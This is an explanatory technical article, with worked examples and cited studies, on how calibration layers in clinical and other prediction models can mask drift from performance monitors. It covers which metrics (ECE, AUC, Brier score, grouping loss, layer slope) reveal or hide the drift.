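# Can calibration layers hide model drift from safety monitors?

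## Models, drift, calibration layers and monitors

A calibration layer is a small function that adjusts a trained model's probabilities to match how often the predicted outcomes actually occur. If a model gives a hundred patients a 20% risk of some complication and 35 of them have it, the layer turns 20% into 35% from then on. It does not change the underlying model, called the base model. Calibration layers are common in medicine and in machine learning generally. Drift is also common. It is a change over time in the data or in how inputs relate to outcomes, and it can make a good model bad. Organisations that depend on a model therefore often run a safety monitor, which is any procedure that checks the model in use and raises an alarm when it may no longer be safe to rely on.

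A calibration layer removes some of the errors that a monitor is meant to detect, so a monitor that reads only the layer's output may raise no alert while the base model gets worse.

In this invented example, a hospital scores 1,000 inpatients a week for the risk of sudden deterioration. The base model is simplified to two scores, and it gives the higher one to 200 patients and the lower one to 800. At the start, 80 of the 200 and 20 of the 800 deteriorate, so the model's risks of 40% and 2.5% are exactly right. Software refits the calibration layer every week on recent outcomes, and the quality office receives a weekly report that compares the corrected risks with what happened. Nurses visit every patient with a risk above 15%.

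Then the laboratory changes one of its tests, and the base model, which relied heavily on that test, begins to sort patients less well. A few months later, 100 patients a week still deteriorate, but only 40 come from the higher group and 60 from the lower. The layer has adjusted and now gives risks of 20% and 7.5%. These are exactly right again, and the weekly report looks as good as it did at the start. The nurses still visit 200 patients a week, but they now reach 40 of the patients who are about to deteriorate, down from 80.

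*Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* (Levy, Coppa and colleagues, 2022) describes a real system of this kind, a survival calculator for hospital patients with COVID-19. It checks itself on a sliding window of 2,000 patients and refits a correction whenever its calibration error passes 0.03. Over 25,677 patients, the error was 0.119 without updates and 0.016 with a simple two-number correction. The model's ability to rank patients barely differed (0.758 against 0.755, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing). The correction hid little in this case, because the ranking had hardly worsened and the researchers tracked it anyway. The hospital with the changed laboratory test has the same kind of system, but there the ranking did suffer.

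### Where a monitor can read

The base model takes inputs such as a patient's age, pulse and blood values and returns a raw output. The calibration layer maps the raw output to a corrected output. A clinician or a rule compares the corrected output with a threshold and makes a decision, and the patient's outcome follows some time later.

Decisions based on a model's scores also change the outcomes used to monitor it. If a high score leads to treatment and the treatment prevents the event, a correct warning looks false in the record. To avoid this problem, Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of confounding*, monitor only the patients who received standard care. They prove that this is valid if treatment depends only on information the monitor also accounts for, or if the bias from unrecorded reasons for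 treatment stays constant over time.

A monitor can collect data at any stage of the pipeline. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) distinguishes data monitoring, which compares inputs from different periods, from model monitoring, which tracks what the model does with those inputs. When outcome labels are available, model monitoring can compare the model's current performance with its performance at validation. Without labels, it can only compare the current distribution of outputs with an earlier one.

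A calibration layer complicates this scheme because there are now two outputs to monitor, raw and corrected, and comparing them with the same outcomes can lead to opposite conclusions. The layer's own coefficients can also be monitored. In a logistic layer, these are a slope and an intercept, which stretch and shift the scores on the log-odds scale (the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*)); a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0 mean no correction. Another option is to count alerts, which requires no outcome data. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues, 2024) describes a hospital that shut down its sepsis prediction service during the COVID-19 pandemic after the alert rate had more than doubled.

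### What the usual measures measure

Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the standard illustration: of 100 predictions that each carry a confidence of 0.8, about 80 should be correct. To put a number on the disagreement they use the expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts forecasts into groups of similar size of risk, takes the gap between the average forecast and the observed frequency in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each by its share of the cases:

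ECE = Σ (cases in group ÷ all cases) × |observed frequency − average forecast|

If the hospital had fitted its layer once and never refitted it, then months later the layer would still predict a 40% risk for the higher group, where the observed rate was 20%, and a 2.5% risk for the lower group, where the observed rate was 7.5%. The ECE would be 0.2 × 0.20 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.08, whereas weekly refitting brings it to zero.

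A forecaster can have an ECE of zero without distinguishing high-risk patients from low-risk ones, by giving every patient the hospital average of 10%.

Discrimination is the extent to which people who have the event score higher than people who do not. The usual measure is the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who deteriorated has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who did not, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. In the hospital, the AUC falls from 0.83 to 0.61.

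The AUC also misses some failures, because it uses only the order of the scores. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) point out in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* that dividing every risk from an ovarian cancer model by 100 would leave the AUC unchanged, even though no woman would then qualify for advanced surgery. They also note that a model can have good calibration and poor discrimination, or the reverse, which makes masking possible.

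The Brier score responds to both. It is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. Lower is better. A forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04 when the event happens and 0.64 when it does not. What counts as low depends on how common the event is. Giving every patient the average risk scores 0.25 when half of all patients have the event and 0.09 when a tenth do.

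| Hospital example | At the start | Months later, layer refitted weekly | Months later, layer left alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected risk, higher / lower group | 40% / 2.5% | 20% / 7.5% | 40% / 2.5% |
| ECE | 0 | 0 | 0.08 |
| AUC | 0.83 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Brier score | 0.0675 | 0.0875 | 0.0975 |
| Patients visited | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Deteriorating patients among them | 80 | 40 | 40 |

The refitted layer helps by lowering the Brier score by 0.01, the full amount due to miscalibration. The rest of the score, the refinement part, has risen from 0.0675 to 0.0875, close to the 0.09 the hospital could get without a model.

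### Kinds of drift

Guan and colleagues classify drift by which part of the data moves. Write *X* for the inputs and *Y* for the outcome.

Drift in the inputs, or covariate shift, changes the mix of cases, *P*(*X*), while patients with the same inputs keep the same risk. One example is a model that learned from elderly patients and now serves younger ones. A base model that estimated every patient's risk correctly would still do so, though its AUC may fall simply because the new patients resemble each other more. A model that was accurate only for the elderly may be badly wrong for the younger patients.

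Drift in the outcome rate, or label shift, changes how common the outcome is, *P*(*Y*), but not what sick or healthy patients look like. An outbreak is the typical case. If the model's risks were correct before, the shift multiplies every patient's odds by the same factor. For example, the factor is 2.25 when the sepsis rate rises from 10% to 20%. The ranking of patients and the AUC do not change, and adjusting the intercept of a logistic layer corrects the error completely.

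Concept shift is drift in the relation between inputs and outcomes. It changes *P*(*Y* | *X*), so the same patient now has a different risk. Guan and colleagues mention new clinical guidelines that give a different label to the same findings. Concept shift can leave the ranking of patients unchanged, as when a better treatment halves everybody's odds of dying. It can also disrupt the ranking, as the laboratory test did, and a calibration layer that preserves the order of the scores cannot repair that. Whether such a layer can mask the drift depends largely on whether the ranking has changed.

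### Why layers are popular

Developers use calibration layers partly because they need little data. Temperature scaling, a very common layer for neural networks, has a single parameter, which multiplies all the model's scores before they become probabilities. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) describes the usual procedure, which is to run the model on a fresh set of labelled cases and choose the parameter that makes the observed labels most likely. The model's top-ranked class stays the same, so accuracy does not change. The method comes with Scikit-learn, a widely used software library, and researchers also apply it to language models, whose calibration tends to worsen when developers fine-tune them with reinforcement learning. Levy and colleagues chose a logistic correction over more extensive updates because it needs fewer patients, has fewer parameters to tune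 and keeps the same predictors.

A calibration layer also leaves the base model unchanged, whether the layer is fixed (fitted once) or updating (refitted as outcomes arrive). Guo and colleagues stress that the network's parameters do not change while the layer is being fitted. This distinguishes a layer from much of what clinicians call recalibration. Bedford, Redfern and colleagues (2024) explain in *Perioperative risk scores* that the word can mean anything from a new intercept to a complete refit, which replaces the base model. *Bayesian logistic regression for online recalibration and revision of risk prediction models* (2021) includes simulations of an updating layer, which applies a continually changing correction to a locked model.

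But the strongest reason is that people act on the numbers. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, compare two British models of ten-year cardiovascular risk. QRISK2-2011 had an AUC of 0.771 and good calibration, while NICE Framingham had an AUC of 0.776 and overestimated risk. The two rank patients about equally well, but at the traditional 20% threshold for treatment, QRISK2-2011 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 and NICE Framingham would select 206. As *Validation, Calibration and Transparency, More than Accuracy* notes, a poorly calibrated model can still put patients in order for review. But a rule that treats a score of 0.3 as a 30% risk needs good calibration.

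### What masking can mean

Masking means removing, weakening or delaying a sign of drift in the data that a monitor reads. These outcomes call for different remedies.

Refitting the calibration layer may remove the sign of drift. In the hospital example, the ECE of the corrected risks is zero both before the laboratory change and after the layer has adjusted to it. Waiting longer or using a larger sample does not help, because the refit removes the calibration error that the report measures.

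A calibration layer may also delay the signs of drift. Feng and colleagues simulated a model whose predictors suddenly lost 80% of their effect on the outcome, and monitored its calibration with a control chart, a running statistic that signals a probable change when it crosses set limits. Continual retraining delayed the median alarm by 80 observations. When the predictors lost only 50% of their effect, retraining often restored calibration before there was enough evidence to trigger an alarm, and the alarm rate dropped below one half. They describe the time to an alarm as a competition between monitoring and updating. Their simulation retrained the model itself, so it applies to calibration layers only by analogy, but there too correction competes with detection.

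Signs of drift may also move to a place nobody checks. The hospital's weekly report is clean, but the slope of its calibration layer, which is visible in the configuration file, has dropped from 1 to about 0.35. The AUC has fallen too. If the nurses had used a threshold of 30% instead of 15%, alerts would have dropped from 200 a week to none, and someone would surely have called to report it. This problem is easy to fix because the evidence already exists and the hospital only has to assign someone to check it.

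The closest thing to a measured case in a real hospital also comes from Feng and colleagues, who replayed the records of 2,434 surgical patients through a model of nausea and vomiting after anaesthesia. With the model locked, the control chart raised an alarm in late 2020 and placed the start of the change at about May of that year. With the model retrained every ten observations, the chart showed no shift in calibration, although the AUC had dropped to 0.59 early in the pandemic and recovered only to 0.63. This looks very much like masking, but it is weaker evidence about calibration layers because the retraining changed the whole model. Monitoring of the retrained version also began only in October 2020, with a baseline that ran from July 2019 into the pandemic. Including some of the change in the baseline could by itself have prevented an alarm.

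A monitor's failure to raise an alarm is a fault only if something that matters has got worse. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* reviews a set of kidney-injury models whose AUC stayed near 0.75 for about a decade, while the incidence of the injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2% and the models increasingly overestimated risk. A calibration layer could have corrected most of that overestimation, and a monitor would then have been right not to raise an alarm. Cabanillas Silva and colleagues followed models for three conditions at two German hospitals, with more than 370,000 cases in all. Calibration shifted for sepsis and delirium, but neither the AUC nor the net benefit changed significantly between years. Net benefit counts correct alerts and subtracts false ones at a weight set by the decision threshold. In the invented hospital, a missing alarm would clearly be a fault, because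 the net benefit at its 15% threshold falls from 0.059 to 0.012, a loss of four fifths.

The cause of a change can matter as well as its present effect. In *Against reflexive recalibration*, Swaminathan, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) argue against correcting a model before asking why it went wrong. They imagine a cancer model from Hospital A that Hospital B recalibrates because the two hospitals grade tissue samples differently. If Hospital B is about to adopt Hospital A's grading method, the original model is the better choice, because the correction will introduce an error on the day of the switch. Until then, the corrected risks match the outcomes at Hospital B, so a monitor that compares the two shows no discrepancy.

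## What a calibration layer changes and what it leaves alone

An ordinary calibration layer takes only the base model's raw output as input, so it must give two cases with the same raw score the same corrected score. It can change what a score means, but it adds no information about the case.

Suppose a base model gives half of all cases a score of 0.9 and the other half 0.1, and both scores match the observed frequencies. After concept shift, the inputs and raw scores look the same, but the event now happens in 60% of the high-scoring cases and 40% of the low-scoring ones. The ECE of the raw scores rises from 0 to 0.3, because every score is now 0.3 away from the observed frequency. An updating layer with enough recent outcomes changes 0.9 to 0.6 and 0.1 to 0.4, so the ECE of its output is 0 again.

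### The standard layers

In the formulas below, *p* is the raw output, *q* is the corrected output, and logit(*p*) is the log-odds of *p*.

Temperature scaling has one parameter, the temperature *T*. For a yes-or-no outcome,

logit(*q*) = logit(*p*) ÷ *T*

With more than two classes, the layer divides every class's final score by *T*. A temperature above 1 pulls the probabilities closer together, and one below 1 pushes them towards 0 and 1. The example needs *T* = 5.4, since logit(0.9) is 2.20 and logit(0.6) is 0.41. Temperature scaling corrects a model that is equally overconfident in both directions, but it can't correct for a change in the outcome rate, because a raw score of 0.5 stays at 0.5 at any temperature. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) points out that unbalanced data also call for an intercept.

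Platt scaling, also called logistic scaling, has that intercept:

logit(*q*) = *a* × logit(*p*) + *b*

Here *a* is the calibration slope and *b* the intercept. In the example, the slope falls from 1 to about 0.18 and the intercept stays at 0. The intercept corrects for label shift, and a slope below 1 corrects overconfidence. But the formula is a straight line on the log-odds scale, so it cannot correct a model whose predictions are accurate for low and medium risks but far too high for the highest ones.

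Some software feeds the layer *p* instead of logit(*p*). No choice of *a* and *b* then leaves the scores unchanged, so the layer distorts scores that were already correct. *From Uncertainty to Precision* (2024) notes that beta calibration, a related method, can leave scores unchanged, but it doesn't recommend any single fix. *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling* (2024) simulated an event with an average probability of about 0.0022. Even with a million calibration cases, the versions that used *p* instead of logit(*p*) severely underestimated the risk for the cases most likely to have the event.

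The linear log-odds form looks different:

*q* = *δp*^*γ* ÷ (*δp*^*γ* + (1 − *p*)^*γ*)

Taking the log-odds of both sides gives logit(*q*) = *γ* × logit(*p*) + ln *δ*. This is Platt scaling again, with *γ* as the slope and ln *δ* as the intercept. In *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift*, Franck, Driscoll and colleagues (2025) fitted it to a neural network that sorted 10,000 test images into vehicles and animals, and got *γ* = 0.17 and *δ* = 0.89. With those values, a raw confidence of 99% becomes 66%. The slope is almost the same as in the worked example, but nothing had drifted. The network was overconfident from the start, so a low slope is a sign of drift only if it used to be higher.

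Isotonic regression has no fixed formula for the curve. It sorts the calibration cases by raw score and finds the corrected values *r* that minimise

Σ (*yᵢ* − *rᵢ*)², subject to *r*₁ ≤ *r*₂ ≤ … ≤ *rₙ*

where *yᵢ* is the outcome, 1 or 0. Berta, Bach and Jordan (2023), in *Classifier Calibration with ROC-Regularized Isotonic Regression*, describe the usual algorithm. It starts with *r* equal to the outcomes. Wherever a value is followed by a smaller one, it pools the two and replaces them with their average, and it goes on until nothing decreases. The result is a staircase in which the height of each step is the observed frequency among the cases on it, so the calibration error on the fitting data is exactly zero. Isotonic regression can repair any distortion that keeps the scores in the right order, including the bends that defeat Platt scaling.

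More flexible layers need more calibration data. In *Obtaining Calibrated Probabilities from Boosting* (2012), Platt scaling did better than isotonic regression with fewer than about 2,000 calibration cases, because isotonic regression overfitted. Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern with a 110-layer network that sorted photographs into 100 classes. Its ECE was 16.5% without a calibration layer, 5.0% with isotonic regression and 1.3% with temperature scaling. Matrix scaling, a version of Platt scaling whose parameters grow with the square of the number of classes, raised the ECE to 25.5%.

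### What happens to the ranking

If *S*₁ is the score of a random case with the event and *S*₀ the score of a random case without it, then

AUC = P(*S*₁ > *S*₀) + ½ P(*S*₁ = *S*₀)

If *h* is a strictly increasing function, such as a logistic layer with a positive slope, then *h*(*S*₁) is greater than *h*(*S*₀) exactly when *S*₁ is greater than *S*₀, and ties stay ties. Every comparison comes out the same, so the AUC cannot change. *proxymate* (2026) gives this proof and concludes that a score that ranks cases badly needs a new model or new features, because a correction of this kind will not help.

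Before the drift in the example, 90% of the events and 10% of the non-events were in the high-scoring half. Events scored higher than non-events in 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 of the pairs and tied in 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. Ties count half, so the AUC was 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90. After the drift, it was 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.60. The layer brings the scores closer together but keeps the high ones above the low ones, so the corrected AUC is also 0.60.

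The most common exception is isotonic regression, though its effect is small. It is not strictly increasing, because it gives all the cases on a step the same value. Berta, Bach and Jordan prove that this never lowers the AUC on the fitting data. The method pools cases whose original order was wrong, and the AUC gives more credit for a tie than for a wrong order. On new data, the ties can raise or lower the AUC. *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (2026) measured the effect of ties with a different, rank-based correction. Strictly increasing versions preserved all 140 AUCs exactly, and versions that allowed ties changed them by at most about 0.0005. Martin-Maroto, Abderrahaman-Elena and de Polavieja (2026) add in *Beyond ECE* that models with several classes can also show small changes, because rescaling the probabilities to sum to 1 makes each one depend on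 the others.

A negative slope matters more. If the drift goes further and the event happens in 40% of the high-scoring cases and 60% of the low-scoring ones, the raw AUC is 0.40, which is worse than guessing. A logistic layer with an unrestricted slope fits a slope of −0.18, which swaps the two groups and produces a corrected AUC of 0.60. Isotonic regression cannot swap them, so it merges them at 0.5 and the AUC is 0.50. The ECE is zero either way. Someone who sees only the corrected AUC would think the base model is mediocre, when it actually ranks cases backwards.

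The largest exception is a layer that uses inputs besides the score. Suppose half of a hospital's wards have an event rate of 80% and the other half 20%. A layer that also knows the ward could give every patient the ward's rate and reach an AUC of 0.80, even if the base model's scores were random. Such a layer is in effect a second model, and its AUC no longer measures the first. The same 2026 study of AUCs shows the effect in real comparisons. Among 239 pairs in which one method ranked cases better within the tasks, pooling the tasks reversed the result in 66. Correcting the scores separately for each task removed all 66 reversals without changing any ranking within a task.

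### Splitting the Brier score

A short derivation separates the calibration part of the Brier score from refinement. Let *S* be the score, *Y* the outcome, and *C* the frequency of the event among all cases with that score. The error *S* − *Y* is the sum of (*S* − *C*) and (*C* − *Y*). Squaring this and averaging gives two squares and a cross-term. The cross-term is zero, because among cases with the same score *S* − *C* is constant and *C* − *Y* averages out to nothing. What remains is

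E[(*S* − *Y*)²] = E[(*S* − *C*)²] + E[*C*(1 − *C*)]

where E stands for the average over all cases. The first term is the calibration term and the second is refinement. For the raw scores after the drift, the calibration term is 0.3² = 0.09 and refinement is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, which together make 0.33. Before the drift, the calibration term was 0 and refinement was 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09.

A layer replaces *S* with some function *g*(*S*). If different raw scores get different corrected scores, the same cases stay grouped together, so *C* and the refinement term do not change. Only the calibration term changes, and it reaches zero when *g*(*S*) = *C*. If the layer merges scores with different event rates, refinement gets worse. The best possible layer therefore lowers the Brier score in the example only from 0.33 to 0.24. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues prove more generally that refinement is the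 lowest loss any function of the score can reach. This also holds for the log loss, the average of −ln of the probability given to the actual outcome. In the example, the log loss rises from 0.33 to 0.98 with the drift and falls to 0.67 with the layer.

The correction can determine whether an alarm goes off. A natural alarm limit would be a Brier score of 0.25, the result of predicting the average risk for every case. After the drift, the Brier score is well over this limit for the raw scores and just under it for the corrected ones.

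*Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) tested the split in a simulation with known true risks. Recalibration brought the calibration term close to zero for all three scores tested and left the loss from information missing in the score essentially unchanged. On real German credit data, recalibration improved the log loss of a logistic regression from 0.73 to 0.55 but worsened that of a random forest from 0.52 to 0.63. The mathematics assumes that the layer uses the true *C*, but a real layer uses an estimate from a limited sample. A rising loss in the corrected scores may therefore come from a badly fitted layer even when the base model is fine.

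A monitor also has to estimate *C*, and it can miss the same errors the layer misses. *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions* (2026) explains that if the true calibration curve bends, a straight-line recalibration measures only the miscalibration that a straight line can remove. Similarly, a monitor that checks a logistic layer by fitting another logistic layer to the same outcomes will always find a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0, even if the corrected risks are badly wrong in part of the range.

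Stricter tests of overconfidence have the same problem. Martin-Maroto and colleagues criticise the ECE because a few very confident mistakes barely change it, and they propose the calibrated size ratio instead. The ratio is the average score over all predictions, where a wrong prediction scores 1 ÷ (1 − confidence) and a correct one scores 0. A calibrated model has a ratio of about 1. In the example, the ratio is 1 before the drift, 4 after it and 1 again once the layer has adjusted. Martin-Maroto and colleagues recommend reading the ratio together with confidence-weighted accuracy, the share of total confidence that went to correct predictions. In the example, this accuracy falls from 0.9 to 0.6 with the drift and stays at 0.6 after the layer adjusts.

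### Cases with the same score and different risks

The refinement of 0.24 after the drift could have two very different causes. The world may have become harder to predict, so that every high-scoring case now has a true risk of 60% and every low-scoring case a true risk of 40%. Or true risks may still be either 90% or 10%, but the base model now puts many cases in the wrong half. If 62.5% of the high-scoring cases have a risk of 90% and the rest have a risk of 10%, the event rate among them is again 60%. With the proportions reversed, the event rate among the low-scoring cases is 40%.

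The ECE, AUC, Brier score, log loss and fitted slope are the same in both situations, but retraining the model could bring the Brier score back to 0.09 only in the second.

The difference between them is the grouping loss, the loss from giving the same score to cases with different true risks. If *Q* is the true risk given all of a case's inputs, then

refinement = E[(*C* − *Q*)²] + E[*Q*(1 − *Q*)]

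The first term is the grouping loss, and the second is the uncertainty that no model with these inputs can remove. The terms are 0 and 0.24 if outcomes have become harder to predict, and 0.15 and 0.09 if the model no longer distinguishes between the cases.

*Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) gives the example of a calibrated model that assigns each person in a group a 60% chance of cancer. The group could include one subgroup in which everyone has cancer and another in which 20% do. Calibration measures miss this because the errors cancel out within the group. *Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (2024) applies the same idea to the confidence scores for language models' answers.

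Nobody can observe *Q* directly, so Perez-Lebel and colleagues estimate a lower bound. They collect cases with similar scores, use a decision tree to split them by the network's internal representation of the input, and measure how much the share of correct predictions differs between the resulting regions. They then remove the part of that difference due to chance and to the grouping of scores.

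Their experiments come close to measuring what the worked example describes. They took image models trained on ordinary photographs and tested them on paintings, toys, tattoos and other renditions. For the recalibrated versions, they fitted isotonic regression on half of the new images, much as an updating layer would adapt after a change, and tested on the other half.

| Model and test data | Accuracy | Calibration loss, before → after recalibration | Grouping loss (lower bound), before → after |
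|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt Tiny, ordinary photographs | 82.1% | 0.028 → 0.000 | 0.002 → 0.002 |
| ConvNeXt Tiny, renditions | 29.0% | 0.017 → 0.000 | 0.036 → 0.039 |
| BART, topics seen in training | 88.2% | 0.026 → 0.000 | 0.000 → 0.000 |
| BART, new topics | 71.1% | 0.091 → 0.000 | 0.015 → 0.015 |

BART is a language model that judged whether a question belonged to a given topic. After recalibration, the calibration loss rounds to zero in every row, including the one where accuracy is only 29%. Even before recalibration, the image model's calibration loss was lower on the renditions than on the photographs, so a calibration monitor could have missed this shift without a calibration layer. The grouping loss rose with both shifts, and recalibration hardly changed it. These are comparisons between datasets, not records of a model drifting in use, but the changes in the data were real and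 the layer had the effect expected from the mathematics.

### Alerts, spread and the layer's own parameters

Suppose an alert goes out whenever the corrected score is above 0.8. Before the drift, half of all cases trigger an alert, and these include 90% of the events. After the drift, the highest corrected score is 0.6, so there are no alerts and sensitivity is zero. Alerts based on the raw scores would still have caught 60% of the events.

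Charpentier and Fernandes Machado prove that any threshold on the output of a non-decreasing layer is equivalent to some threshold on the raw score. With a slope of 0.18, an alert threshold of 0.8 on the corrected score is equivalent to one of about 0.9995 on the raw score, so the layer has in effect raised the threshold without anyone deciding to. This may be the right result if acting on a case is worthwhile only when its risk exceeds 80%, since the model can no longer identify such cases. But the event is as common as before, and a team that watches only for too many alerts could mistake the lack of alerts for good news. With a threshold of 0.5, the number of alerts would have stayed the same, while sensitivity would have dropped from 0.9 to 0.6.

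The standard deviation of the corrected scores also shrinks, from 0.4 to 0.1. For perfectly calibrated scores, the Brier score equals the variance of the outcome minus the variance of the scores. It rises from 0.25 − 0.16 = 0.09 before the drift to 0.25 − 0.01 = 0.24 after it, so the drop in spread shows the whole loss of refinement. The spread of the raw scores stays the same because the drift did not change the inputs. Here the corrected scores would be more informative than the raw ones to a monitor without outcome data.

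The spread can change for other reasons, such as a more uniform group of patients or a different type of layer. In *Obtaining Calibrated Probabilities from Boosting*, isotonic regression produced coarse histograms of scores, while Platt scaling produced smooth ones. Fernandes Machado, Charpentier and colleagues found in *Post-Calibration Techniques* that either method can improve calibration while moving the distribution of scores further from that of the true probabilities.

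The fitted slope is easier to interpret. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues analyse a simple model with two equally common classes and normally distributed inputs, in which the best slope equals the model's expertise divided by its confidence. Expertise measures how closely the model's weights line up with the ideal ones, and confidence measures how extreme its scores are. If the base model and the inputs stay the same, the model's confidence does too, so the slope falls in proportion to any loss of expertise.

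The observed-to-expected ratio, the number of events divided by the sum of the predicted risks, is a common check. It fails here even without a layer because the scores that are too high offset those that are too low, so the ratio stays at 1. The table gives it alongside the other statistics, assuming the layer has had enough outcomes to fit the new rates exactly.

| Statistic | Before drift | After drift, raw | After drift, corrected | Does the refitted layer hide the drift? |
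|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | 0.30 | 0 | Yes, completely |
| Observed-to-expected ratio | 1 | 1 | 1 | Nothing to hide here; it would hide a change in the outcome rate |
| Brier score | 0.09 | 0.33 | 0.24 | Partly; 0.09 of the 0.24 increase disappears |
| Log loss | 0.33 | 0.98 | 0.67 | Partly; almost half of the increase disappears |
| AUC | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.60 | No, if the layer is strictly increasing and uses only the score |
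| Alert rate at a threshold of 0.8 | 50% | 50% | 0% | No, it reveals the drift; at a threshold of 0.5 the rate would not change |
| Standard deviation of scores | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.10 | No, it reveals the drift |
| Slope of the layer | 1 | no layer | 0.18 | No, if someone records it |

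## Layers fitted once and then left in place

A fixed layer applies the same function to every score for as long as it is in use. If the observed frequencies change, the corrected outputs no longer match them, and a monitor that compares the two will usually find the difference. An updating layer, by contrast, hides drift because it changes along with the data.

Suppose a base model scores half of all cases at 0.9 and the other half at 0.1, but is overconfident from the start, because the event happens in 80% of the high-scoring cases and 20% of the low-scoring ones. The developer fits a temperature of 1.6, which turns 0.9 into 0.8 and 0.1 into 0.2, and then leaves it unchanged. Drift later brings the event rates to 60% and 40%. The ECE rises from 0.1 to 0.3 for the raw scores and from 0 to 0.2 for the corrected scores. The increase is the same, but the corrected scores start with no calibration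 error.

The calibration slope behaves similarly. The slope needed to calibrate the raw scores was 0.63 at launch and is 0.18 after the drift. Because the layer still applies a slope of 0.63, the slope needed to calibrate the corrected scores has fallen from 1 to 0.18/0.63, or 0.29. A monitor that fits a slope to the corrected scores can detect the whole change.

The exceptions arise when the old correction and the new error interact. The table adds two invented cases to the one above. Scores and rates are for the higher-scoring half, and the lower half mirrors them.

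| | Raw → corrected score | Event rate, launch → after drift | AUC | Raw ECE | Corrected ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident model | 0.9 → 0.8 | 80% → 60% | 0.80 → 0.60 | 0.1 → 0.3 | 0 → 0.2 |
| Underconfident model | 0.8 → 0.9 | 90% → 80% | 0.90 → 0.80 | 0.1 → 0 | 0 → 0.1 |
| Calibrated model, overcautious layer | 0.9 → 0.8 | 90% → 70% | 0.90 → 0.70 | 0 → 0.2 | 0.1 → 0.1 |

With the underconfident model, drift makes the raw scores look better and the corrected ones worse, so the raw scores are misleading and the problem shows up in the corrected ones. If the event rate fell further, to 60%, the correction would increase the ECE from 0.2 for the raw scores to 0.3.

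The overcautious layer masks drift. Its scores are 0.1 too low at launch and 0.1 too high afterwards. The ECE stays at 0.1 because it measures the size of an error but not its direction, while the AUC drops from 0.90 to 0.70. This can only happen if the layer was wrong to begin with, because a layer that was exactly right at launch can't still be right after the event rates behind its scores have changed.

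Isotonic regression is a smaller exception because it gives all raw scores within a step the same corrected score, so a monitor that tracks only the distribution of corrected scores misses any movement of raw scores within that range.

### Why the old temperature stops fitting

Bahi (2026), in *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?*, derives the exact error for a simple kind of graph network, a model that classifies items partly by averaging over the items linked to them. A fraud detector might, for example, classify an account partly by the accounts it trades with. If the model was calibrated at launch, a prediction with log-odds *t* has a stated confidence of σ(*t*), where σ converts log-odds into a probability, but after a shift its accuracy is σ(*κt*). A *κ* below 1 means the model is overconfident, a *κ* above 1 means it is underconfident, and a temperature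 of 1/*κ* corrects either error.

The value of *κ* follows from how well the averaged inputs separate the classes. With two classes, their average distance from the midpoint is *m* = (2*h* − 1)*r*, where *h* is the share of links that join items of the same class and *r* is the distance before averaging. Their variance *v* is proportional to 4*h*(1 − *h*)*r*² + *s*², where *s*² is the noise in the inputs. If the number of links per item stays the same, then

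*κ* = (*m* ÷ *v* after the shift) ÷ (*m* ÷ *v* at launch)

If *r* = *s* = 1 and *h* falls from 0.9 to 0.7, perhaps because fraudsters have begun to trade more with honest customers, then *κ* is about 0.37, and predictions made with 90% confidence are right 69% of the time. If *h* rises instead, the model becomes underconfident. The layer does not respond to *h*, so the temperature chosen at launch is wrong in both cases. On five real graphs, Bahi found that a single new temperature restored calibration when he chose it using the true labels, but estimating it without labels was unreliable.

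### Tests on shifted data

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, by Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), is the standard reference on fixed layers under shift. They fitted temperature scaling on data like the training data, then tested it on increasingly altered data. They altered images from CIFAR-10 (ten classes) and ImageNet (a thousand classes) with 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, at five intensities. For advertising clicks, they replaced a growing share of the categorical inputs with random values. The table gives the ECE at the lower quartile, median and upper quartile of all the altered datasets, with an ensemble (the average of ten separately trained networks) for comparison.

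| Data | No layer | Temperature scaling | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.057 / 0.127 / 0.288 | 0.022 / 0.049 / 0.180 | 0.031 / 0.037 / 0.110 |
| ImageNet | 0.057 / 0.102 / 0.164 | 0.031 / 0.072 / 0.129 | 0.022 / 0.032 / 0.053 |
| Advertising clicks | 0.041 / 0.097 / 0.135 | 0.055 / 0.113 / 0.149 | 0.044 / 0.100 / 0.141 |

Ovadia and colleagues concluded that good calibration on familiar data does not guarantee good calibration on shifted data. Temperature scaling still beat no correction on the image data, but on the click data it did worse at all three quartiles.

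The same figures give a rough idea of how much a fixed layer would weaken an alarm. Between the lower and upper quartiles, the ECE on the click data rises by 0.094 with or without the layer. On ImageNet it rises by 0.107 without the layer and 0.098 with it. The difference is large only on CIFAR-10, where the ECE rises by 0.231 without the layer and 0.158 with it. Even there, the corrected ECE at the upper quartile is eight times that at the lower one. These figures compare datasets and do not come from a monitor running over time, but they are consistent with the arithmetic, which shows that most of the new error remains after the layer is applied.

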